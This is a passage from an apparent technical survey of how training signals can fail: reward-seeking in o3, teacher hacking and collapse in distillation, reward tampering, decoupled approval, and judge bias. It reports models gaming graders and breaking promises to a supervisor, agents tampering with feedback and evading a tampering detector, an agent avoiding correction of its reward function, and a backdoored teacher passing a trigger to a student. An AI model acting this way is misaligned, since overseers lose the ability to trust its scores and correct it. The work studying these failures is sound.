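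The self-praising student may have learned phrases that score well, without any internal representation of the judge. A more general strategy is to learn what the grader favours and aim at that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research. They measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

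Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's website, that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model gives the same answers as one that follows the developers' intentions, so developers cannot use training scores to tell the two apart.

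To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and style guides. In these, the grader preferred one coding style, f, and another authority, either users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

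grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

The styles were neutral choices, such as single versus double quotation marks. The opposing authority is necessary because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same style. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, since a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested.

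They applied the method to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete the task without it. The table shows the percentage of times it broke the promise.

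| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of its gap came from becoming more honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty.

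Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to game its tests raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. On short programming tasks, models trained to please one authority showed the largest gaps in favour of that authority. The researchers could not rule out that other differences between the documents favoured one authority. Their main results come from coding tasks and unreleased versions of a single model, so they may not hold for other models or tasks.

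A reward-seeking student would do well in training even if a frozen grader scored every answer correctly. The student's behaviour could then change when no grader is present, or when it predicts that the grader will give high scores to something the developers do not want. Freezing the grader does not prevent this. It may make the grader's scoring criteria easier to learn by keeping them constant, although the o3 experiments did not compare fixed graders with changing ones.

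## Distillation from a frozen teacher

A frozen language model can score text without being trained as a grader, because it assigns a probability to every token it processes. Distillation trains a student on those probabilities, but they can be a poor measure of the quality of the student's own text.

### Stored text and student-written text

In the older form of distillation, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts and developers store them. The student then learns to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising

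−E[ log π_θ(y) ]

where the average is over the teacher's answers. Apart from a constant that does not depend on the student, this is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, D_KL(π_T ‖ π_θ). Developers can also match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token it happened to choose.

Stored answers contain only the teacher's text, so the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would not have made, it must continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further errors more likely.

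On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch because the student writes the answer. The teacher processes the answer only once, to compute each token's probability given the text before it, which takes much less computing time than writing an answer of the same length.

### The teacher as a reward model

Write h for the text so far and a for the next token. On-policy distillation usually minimises the divergence from the student to the teacher, averaged over text that the student wrote. At a given h, this is

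D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_T) = E[ log π_θ(a|h) − log π_T(a|h) ]

with a drawn from the student. The entropy of the student's next-token distribution is H = −E[ log π_θ(a|h) ]. Substituting this and reversing the sign gives

−D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_T) = E[ log π_T(a|h) ] + H

Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the teacher's average log-probability for the student's tokens, plus a bonus for the student's entropy. The teacher acts as a reward model whose reward for a token is log π_T(a|h). The best student reproduces the teacher's whole distribution, whereas without the entropy bonus it would always choose the teacher's most probable token.

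In practice, training uses a policy gradient in which each sampled token has its own score, or advantage:

A = log π_T(a|h) − log π_θ(a|h)

A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula includes the student's current log-probability, so the advantage changes during training even though the teacher does not. Developers apply a stop-gradient to the advantage, which removes only a term that averages to zero.

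A student that maximised this reward would match the teacher at every point it could reach, so it would produce the same distribution of answers and be as good as the teacher. Any failure must therefore come from the teacher's own errors or from a student that has not reached the optimum. Ordinary reward models lack this property, because the answer they score highest may be terrible.

### The claim that the signal cannot be hacked

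The best-known argument for the method is *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score per answer, while a teacher gives one per token, so the student gets far more information from the same text. It cites results from the Qwen team, who reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

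In its own experiment, Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 stored solutions, which brought it to 60% on the same competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% with stored text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but this estimate relies on extrapolating a trend.

A frozen earlier copy of the student can also serve as the teacher. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised it to 83%, and the student's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

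Thinking Machines calls the divergence "unhackable", in the sense that a low value "always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behavior", but this is "from the teacher model's point of view".

The qualification allows for a teacher that is wrong. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which attackers gave the teacher a hidden harmful behaviour, set off by a trigger in the prompt. A clean student learned the behaviour from this teacher, while becoming better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The attack also required prompts containing the trigger, so it is not evidence that such behaviour arises by itself.

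Even with a competent teacher, a token's score does not show whether the answer is correct. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

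### Teacher hacking on a fixed dataset

A student can move closer to its teacher while moving further from what the teacher was meant to represent. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. They needed a known target to measure it, so they used a third model, the oracle, to define correct behaviour. The gold reward model has the same role in studies of over-optimisation.

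The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million. Both first trained on the oracle's summaries of 25,000 news articles. The student then trained for 50 passes on the teacher's summaries of 200,000 articles. Tiapkin and colleagues used separate articles to track the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy metric) and from the oracle (the golden metric).

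At first, the student got closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Later, it kept getting closer to the teacher but moved away from the oracle. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student gets worse at imitating the teacher on new prompts.

The student can move closer to the teacher while moving further from the oracle. Suppose the oracle gives a word a probability of 0.6, the teacher gives it 0.8, and the student starts at 0.5. The student matches the oracle when it reaches 0.6, then moves away from it as it continues towards 0.8.

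But the teacher's errors cannot be the whole explanation. Reusing the same text must also have contributed to the damage, because the problem disappeared when Tiapkin and colleagues kept the same teacher and replaced the stored summaries with fresh ones for each batch. Both distances then fell throughout, whether the teacher or the student wrote the new text. In the calculation above, by contrast, fresh text would still have led the student to 0.8.

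Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. In one test, they kept the number of stored summaries the same but used a half or a fifth as many articles, with several summaries of each. The training loss and the distance from the teacher barely changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. When they instead enlarged the dataset by storing two or three summaries of every article, the student ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

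When the student wrote fresh text for 10% of the training batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem disappeared. Training for only one to three passes over the stored text also avoided the problem.

The pattern was similar for translation and instruction-following, and for two other measures of divergence, including the one used in on-policy distillation. But using less varied prompts had almost no effect on translation. With the largest teacher and a student of 77 million parameters, the student's distance from the teacher also rose slightly, which Tiapkin and colleagues class as ordinary overfitting. The two failures are closely related, since both come from training too long on too little text.

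Developers on a real project have no oracle, but they can measure the student's distance from the teacher on new prompts. With fresh data, this distance fell in a straight line when plotted against training time on log-log axes. Teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line, so such a departure may serve as a warning.

### Collapse on student-written text

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that student-written text led to a large improvement with one pair of models but a collapse with another, so it may be a less safe choice than Tiapkin and colleagues' results suggest.

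In the successful pair, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. In the other pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Each student trained for 100 rounds on mathematics problems. The table gives results on three years of AIME problems. Answers were limited to 16,384 tokens for the JustRL pair and 8,192 for the Qwen3 pair.

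| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Cut off at the limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Its student, after | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Its student, after | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

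The JustRL student gained 16.2 points and came close to its teacher. The Qwen3 student almost never finished an answer, and 38% of its answers were severely repetitive, although its teacher rarely ran on and never repeated itself severely. The student's accuracy still rose by 5.2 points, which is possible because the marking program could accept a correct number even if the text after it never ended.

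In both pairs, the training loss settled smoothly, with no sign of the collapse. The Qwen3 student also became far better at distinguishing the answers its teacher scored highest from those the teacher scored lowest. Cui and colleagues conclude that training had succeeded at the wrong objective.

They traced the problem to scores the teacher was already giving before training. They sampled answers from each untrained student, ranked them by average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. With the JustRL teacher, answers in the higher-scoring groups were shorter and more often correct. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, answers in the highest-scoring groups were almost never correct, and they were the longest and most repetitive. One answer in the top group, to a problem about a woman's walking speed, consisted of a few stray characters followed by "T 10" 2,043 times.

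Distillation then made such answers more common, just as it made correct answers more common in the successful pair. Cui and colleagues found that even the successful students mainly became more reliable at problems they could already solve. The JustRL student's success rate rose on 91% of those problems, but its advantage over the untrained student disappeared when each model had 256 attempts per problem.

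Further sampling and checking by hand left no problem that only a distilled student had solved. The check was biased towards this result, because only the untrained student received extra attempts. Still, the result fits the view of the teacher as a reward model, which changes how often the student gives each answer without adding new ones.

### Why good writing does not guarantee good scoring

Suppose the student's text has already begun to repeat itself. The student gives "repeat" a probability of 0.5 and some fresh token 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The advantages are

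repeat: ln(0.9 / 0.5) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59
fresh token: ln(0.1 / 0.5) = ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61

Both push the student towards repeating until it also gives "repeat" a probability of 0.9, where the divergence is zero. By then, the chance of ten more repetitions in a row has risen from 0.1% to 35%.

The teacher's own answers would not reveal this problem. If the teacher starts a loop in only one answer in a thousand, its writing will look excellent, even if it nearly always continues a loop that has already started. Scoring a student depends on the probabilities the teacher gives after the student's text rather than after its own, and the student's text may be of a kind the teacher never produces.

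In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model continue repetitive passages written by students, always choosing the most probable token. The teacher kept up the repetition in 93% of cases. In a separate test, repeating a passage sixteen times reduced the divergence between teacher and student by a factor of 63. During distillation, the share of student answers containing loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

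Yu and colleagues describe this as the student hacking the teacher by steering it into text where the two agree. But the usual training rule does not directly reward this steering, because a token's score does not include the scores of later tokens. Repetitive loops more likely spread because their tokens score well, and an update that strengthens repetition in one answer also strengthens it in others.

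*Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang et al., 2026) provides evidence for this account. In three pairs of models, distillation improved accuracy at first. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all training answers began to hit the length limit, and accuracy on test problems dropped sharply. Repetitive tokens had a higher average advantage than other tokens from the beginning but were too rare to matter. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest. Each update therefore made repetition more common, which increased its influence on the next update.

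These loops also show where the claim that the signal is "unhackable" fails. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a low total does mean that the student writes much as the teacher would. But a low average per token does not. Cui and colleagues' Qwen3 student hit the length limit in 99.4% of its answers and the teacher in 2.1%. A difference that large in the frequency of one outcome requires a divergence over whole answers of at least

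0.994 × ln(0.994 / 0.021) + 0.006 × ln(0.006 / 0.979) ≈ 3.8

Averaged over 8,160 tokens, this could be less than 0.0005 per token. A long loop can therefore bring the average close to zero, because the disagreement about whether to enter the loop is limited to a few tokens.

The total advantage of an answer is not a reliable measure of progress either. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports runs in which it kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Some students wrote until they reached the length limit, and others ended up producing very short answers.

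A teacher can also discourage repetition. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) combined a teacher's scores with a reward for correct final answers. In one run with a small Llama student, the updates from the correctness reward were about 10,000 times larger than those from the teacher. The student began to check its answer over and over, which the teacher penalised but the correctness reward did not. Restoring the teacher's influence kept the answers short and raised the average reward from 0.07 to 0.82.

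### When two models stop in different ways

Some of the runaway length has a more mundane cause, a mismatch between the special markers that models produce to end their answers. Two models can use different markers even if they share a vocabulary. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found this mismatch in the pair that collapsed for Cui and colleagues. Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually stops with a general end-of-text marker, while Qwen3-4B tends to use one that ends a turn in a chat.

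The teacher's scores therefore penalise the student for ending an answer with its usual marker. If the student gives that marker a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the advantage is about −6.7, even if the teacher would also end the answer there. The student learns to avoid its own marker but does not learn to use the teacher's, which it almost never samples because it gives that marker a probability of about one in 100 billion. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the student's probability of using its own marker at the end of an answer fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

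Adding each model's probabilities for the two end-of-answer markers meant that the advantage compared how likely each model was to stop at all. This kept answers much closer to the teacher's length, and it also worked for pairs of Llama and Gemma models. Accepting either marker as the end of an answer did not help, because the scores stayed the same.

The mismatch probably accounts for some of the 99.4% of answers that Cui and colleagues' student failed to finish, but runaway length has other causes too. In a run with another model family, K2-Horizon, the student's answers grew longer again late in training, after it had already adopted the teacher's marker.

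### Masking, warm-up and other remedies

Cui and colleagues tested two remedies that leave the teacher unchanged. Masking removes cut-off or otherwise failed answers from the update. Warm-up fine-tunes the student on examples before distillation, so it rarely writes the kind of text the teacher overrates. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions. Before distillation, the base student's average was 1.4%.

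| Teacher | No remedy (%) | Masking (%) | Warm-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 10.9 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5 | 13.1 | – |

Cui and colleagues found that, without a remedy, a teacher with 30 billion parameters was hardly better than one with 4 billion, because the larger teachers gave high scores to similar kinds of bad answers.

In the masked run with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the student at first behaved much as it had without masking. As faulty answers accumulated, masking removed them from the updates and the student recovered, even though only about 10% of its answers still contributed to training. The recovery suggests that mismatched markers were not the main cause of this collapse, because masking does not remove the penalty on the marker at the end of each completed answer.

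Masking answers that reach the length limit would miss some loops. One of the untrained student's highest-scoring answers repeated a meaningless string more than 2,000 times and stopped well before the limit.

With warm-up, the collapse did not occur. The comparison is not entirely fair because the fine-tuned student started out more accurate, but Cui and colleagues regard that higher accuracy as part of the remedy. Thinking Machines' main experiment also fine-tuned the student on stored solutions before on-policy distillation, which may be one reason it went smoothly.

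Luo and colleagues also mixed complete, high-quality solutions into every batch alongside the student's own text and added a KL penalty. Together, these changes prevented the collapse and improved average accuracy by 7.2% over ordinary on-policy distillation. Cui and colleagues also used a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, but the Qwen3 student still collapsed, so a weak penalty may not be enough.

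If the teacher gives a sampled token a probability near zero, the token's advantage can be hugely negative. In Yu and colleagues' runs, 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient, so they limited the size of these penalties. They also trained the student directly on the teacher's sixteen most probable tokens wherever the student gave them too little probability, because the student would rarely sample them itself.

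When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ordinary on-policy distillation left average accuracy on nine benchmarks unchanged at 6.9%. The revised method raised it to 20.3% and cut the average answer from about 22,400 tokens to 7,300. For a teacher-student pair whose probabilities were more alike at the start, the revised method made a difference of only one percentage point, from 45.7% to 46.7%.

All of these methods assume that agreeing with the teacher is worthwhile wherever training applies the teacher's scores. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) drops that assumption. It weights each token the teacher favours by how much choosing it would change the student's expected success at the task, so a token that lowers the chance of success counts against the student even if the teacher gives it a high probability. The paper proves that this objective increases the average task reward, whereas ordinary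 on-policy distillation may raise or lower it. But the method needs a task reward, so it does not help where the teacher is the only source of judgement.

### When fresh text helps

Student-written text prevented teacher hacking in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments but led to a collapse in one experiment by Cui and colleagues. The results are compatible because the text created different problems in the two studies.

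Tiapkin and colleagues found that the problem came from repeated training on the same stored answers. Fresh text solved it, and text from the teacher worked as well as text from the student. Their student had also learned from 25,000 of the oracle's summaries before distillation began, so it was probably already writing text that the teacher could score sensibly.

Cui and colleagues' Qwen3 student had no such preparation. Its text was always fresh, but some of it was so unlike the teacher's writing that the teacher's scores were misleading. Generating more text gave those errors more influence. The choice of divergence does not explain why the studies' results differ, because Tiapkin and colleagues found no hacking with fresh text when they used the same divergence as Cui and colleagues. The models and tasks differed too much to rule out other causes, such as answer length, and neither study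 varied both the freshness of the text and the reliability of the teacher's scores.

Both remedies produce a similar mixture of stored and student-written text. Tiapkin and colleagues added student-written text to a stored dataset, while Luo and colleagues added stored solutions to student-written text. Either can work if the training text is varied and the teacher's scores on it are reliable.

Developers can test the second condition before training, as Cui and colleagues did, by sampling the student's answers and checking whether the teacher scores the good ones above the bad. They need some other way to tell which of the sampled answers are good. The test also covers only what the student writes at the start, so developers would need to repeat it during a long training run as the student changes.

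## Separating the evaluator from the model it scores

If the student can tamper with scores before they reach the training process, training can use a wrong score even when a frozen evaluator scored the answer correctly. Freezing keeps the evaluator's weights from changing, but it does not control who can access the evaluator, what information it has, or whether it makes the same mistakes as the student. Those depend on how separate the evaluator is from the student.

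### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for cases where an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The agent may alter the reward function, for instance by editing the program that computes it or influencing the human feedback that trains it. It may also alter the information the function receives, as a cleaning robot does when it closes its eyes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from exploiting a flawed reward function that still works as designed.

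A student that only writes text for a grader on another computer has little opportunity to tamper with the grading. It has more when it can run code, edit files or interact with the people who rate it. For example, an assistant trained on its user's satisfaction could learn to make the user easier to satisfy.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, designed a training rule for agents that can corrupt their own feedback. At each step:

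1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action k, the query, from the same policy, and does not carry it out.
3. A supervisor rates how good k would be in the current situation s. This rating is the approval δ(s, k).
4. The agent receives the rating, which the effects of a may have corrupted.
5. A policy-gradient update makes k more or less likely according to the rating received.

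In ordinary approval training, the supervisor rates the action the agent just took, so an action that corrupts the feedback raises its own rating. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between working, which the supervisor rates 1, and pressing a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. In ordinary training, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10. With decoupling, the agent has pressed the button half the time whichever action is being rated, so the button adds an average of 5 points to both ratings. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, which preserves working's one-point lead.

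In general, the agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where c is the corruption caused by a. The expected update is

E[ (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇_θ log π_θ(k|s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) · ∇_θ log π_θ(k|s) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(k|s) ]

The last term is the product of two averages because a and k are independent. The second average is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The corruption makes individual updates noisier but does not change their average direction.

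This proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only their own ratings. If the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button, its average rating is 10 times the probability that the agent presses it. That average is 5 at a probability of 50%, so training favours the button, but only 0.5 at 5%, so training favours working. Uesato and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that decoupling may still be effective when such actions are rare enough.

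The supervisor's approval must also be accurate and account for long-term consequences, because the agent maximises only the approval for its next action. Decoupling may make this harder, since the supervisor never sees what the queried action would have led to.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The simulation stored each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw. Approval came from a network trained beforehand on the true rewards. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

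| Agent | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78 | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6 | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6 | 14.8 |

In the approval runs, the agents changed the judging network's verdict after the network had produced it. They did not change the network itself, so freezing it could not have helped.

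Decoupling lowered the tampering rate from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for the agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The larger fall, from 78% to 18%, came from training on immediate approval. An agent trained this way threw blocks it met on its way to the apples but did not go looking for them. Immediate approval alone might help much less in a task where the best route offers many chances to tamper. The results are averages of only two runs per agent, though the approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs.

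The penalty failed in the same way as the probe penalties in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Before it was used in training, the detector flagged 98% of episodes from a standard agent. The agent trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being flagged in 46% of episodes.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that plans ahead may find that changing its reward function would earn it more reward later. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. Let S_t be the state of the world and Θ_t the reward function in force at time t. A standard agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times, so it can gain by changing Θ_t. Under the remedy, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. It scores the whole plan by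 the reward function in force when it makes the plan, so changing the function later earns nothing by itself.

The agent may still have a reason to protect its current reward function from correction. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change the function's settings itself.

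- A standard agent changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- An agent that judges plans by the current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges plans by the current function, but plans as if that function will always guide it, does not avoid the user. It is corrected and collects diamonds.

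The third agent has no incentive to influence its reward function as long as two assumptions hold. The function must not affect the world directly, as it would if people could inspect it and respond. It must also score only the state of the world and not its own settings. The evaluator stays fixed while the agent compares plans, but developers can correct it between plans. The method does not help if the current function is wrong and nobody corrects it, or if the agent can feed the function false information, a problem that Everitt and colleagues treat separately.

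### DeepSeekMath-V2

When the student writes mathematical proofs, interference matters less than whether the evaluator notices errors that the student misses. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in a single response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened. Their employer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a training system around that verifier.

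The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier on experts' grades of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Adding its grade to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. Some of that improvement could come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

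The proof generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, in the same format as the verifier's reports. If the output is correctly formatted, the reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score and m is the grade for the quality of its assessment. A proof with a fatal flaw earns nothing if the generator calls it perfect, and up to 0.24 if the generator describes the flaw accurately. A complete proof earns 0.76 if the generator scores it 0, and up to 1 if it recognises that the proof is sound. Honest assessment always pays, but never as much as a correct proof.

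The formula measures honesty as agreement with the verifier. If the verifier passes a flawed proof, the generator gets the highest reward by passing it too. Shao and colleagues say they aim to make the model explicitly aware of its reward function so that it can maximise the reward by reasoning. This deliberately encourages a form of reward-seeking, which is useful only to the extent that the verifier's standards are right.

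The models are also closely related. The generator starts from the verifier's weights, and in later rounds the verifier starts from a model that combines both abilities, so the two probably share some blind spots. The outside information comes from mathematicians, but in the last two rounds an automated procedure replaced them as the source of new labels. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and a fault counted only if a majority of meta-verifications confirmed it. Shao and colleagues say that, in spot checks, the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement.

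Human experts graded the final competition proofs, so those results don't depend on the verifier. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. A single model wrote, checked and revised the proofs, with 64 checks for each proof. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed every check, and on the other problems the model usually found real faults. A student can therefore learn to assess itself well from a separate evaluator, though the results don't show how much of the system's success came from the separation.

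### Judges and their relatives

Evaluators can be more or less independent of the student. Models from the same family, such as Qwen or Gemma, come from one developer and usually share much of their training data and methods.

| Evaluator | What it shares with the student | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different prompt | Knowledge, errors and any drift | Often accepts its own mistakes |
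| Another model in the family | Much of the training data and style | Tends to favour familiar text |
| A model from another family | Some public data and common habits | Can be persuaded by wrong answers |
| A program or proof checker | No learned judgement | Covers only what developers can specify |

A language model judging its own text may score it highly because the text is good, so measuring the model's bias requires comparing its score with other judges' scores for the same text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made this comparison using answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. The effect did not depend on the judges knowing who had written each answer.

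*Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges' preferences for related models, and no judge scores its own text. It cites Pombal and colleagues' finding that judges favour models from their own family when grading against a rubric, and Wataoka and colleagues' work linking self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge. To test the role of predictability, the study records the probability each judge assigns to each answer and measures how the estimated family preference changes when the analysis includes that probability.

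Other experiments found little or no such preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list and then judge one another's choices. When the judges were not told which model had made each choice, they did not favour their own. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship removes the effect of the label, but a judge can still respond to a familiar style.

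*BAITBENCH* (2026) used AI judges to decide whether AI agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Neither the Claude judge nor the GPT judge was significantly more lenient towards its own family. The estimated differences were −0.82 and +2.51 percentage points, both compatible with zero. A judge from a third family agreed with them on 93.5% and 96.4% of 1,258 runs. Deciding whether an agent used a shortcut may leave less room for taste than deciding which of two answers is better, because the question is more concrete.

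An evaluator's bias towards the student's text does little harm in training if it raises the scores of all the student's answers equally, because the baseline subtracts it. *Rubric Dropout* uses the same reasoning to detect gaming. It grades the student every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant bias in either judge doesn't make the gap between their scores grow, so a widening gap suggests that the student is learning to game the training judge.

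*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found that its judge's leniency had not produced the agent's improvement. The judge came from the same model family as the agent and was too lenient in seven of its nine disagreements with a human about factual support. When a judge from another family rescored 12 tasks, the agent's gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judge. The experiment improved the agent's prompts without changing its weights.

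A judge's bias can distort training when it affects some of the student's answers more than others. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge can pass on one of its traits, such as preferring one animal to another, through its scores. One setting used two judges with opposite traits, both built from the student's own model, and the difference between their scores pushed the student towards the trait in all 16 runs. On the same answers, judges from another model family pushed against the trait in 13 of 16 runs when measured at the start of training, but mostly towards it at the end. Both effects were weak, with correlations of about 0.1 at the start, but only the judges related to the student pushed consistently in one direction.

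### Giving the evaluator different information

A judge from another model family can still accept the same wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and also judged them, with no answer key. In three of five runs, it came to pass an inflated share of the solutions. A smaller Qwen model also judged the solutions from two of these runs, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. Gemma had learned to write wrong answers that were persuasive more generally, not just to itself.

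The Qwen model did far better when it had to solve each problem before seeing the proposed answer, accepting only one or two of 196 wrong answers. The inflation did not appear in any of three training runs that used this kind of judge. The judge's own solution gave it information that the student could not influence. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem, which becomes less likely as the problems get harder.

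A second judge that audits the first has the same weakness if both respond to the same cues. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that most people prefer a certain answer. An auditor from the same model family as the first judge recovered only a fraction of the accuracy the first judge had lost. Auditors from other families could help more, but the best choice depended on the cue, and no model tested was reliably accurate under all the cues.

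Developers can also bar judges from scoring related models. *CoEval* (2026), a system for comparing models, never has a judge score a model from the same vendor. This prevents judges from favouring their own family in the results, but it doesn't remove errors common to every family.

### Programs and proof checkers

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and for these a program can replace the judge. He and colleagues give the example of finding an antiderivative, a function whose slope at every point equals a given function. Finding one can be hard, but a program can test a proposed answer by comparing its slope with the given function at a few points. If the given function is 2x · cos(x²) and the student proposes sin(x²), the given function and the slope of the student's answer are both about 1.08 at x = 1. Such tests catch nearly all wrong answers with little computation.

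Tests can check code, and the program Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. He et al. also list DeepSeekMath-V2 among systems that benefit from easy checking, but its verifier is a language model and can accept a false proof.

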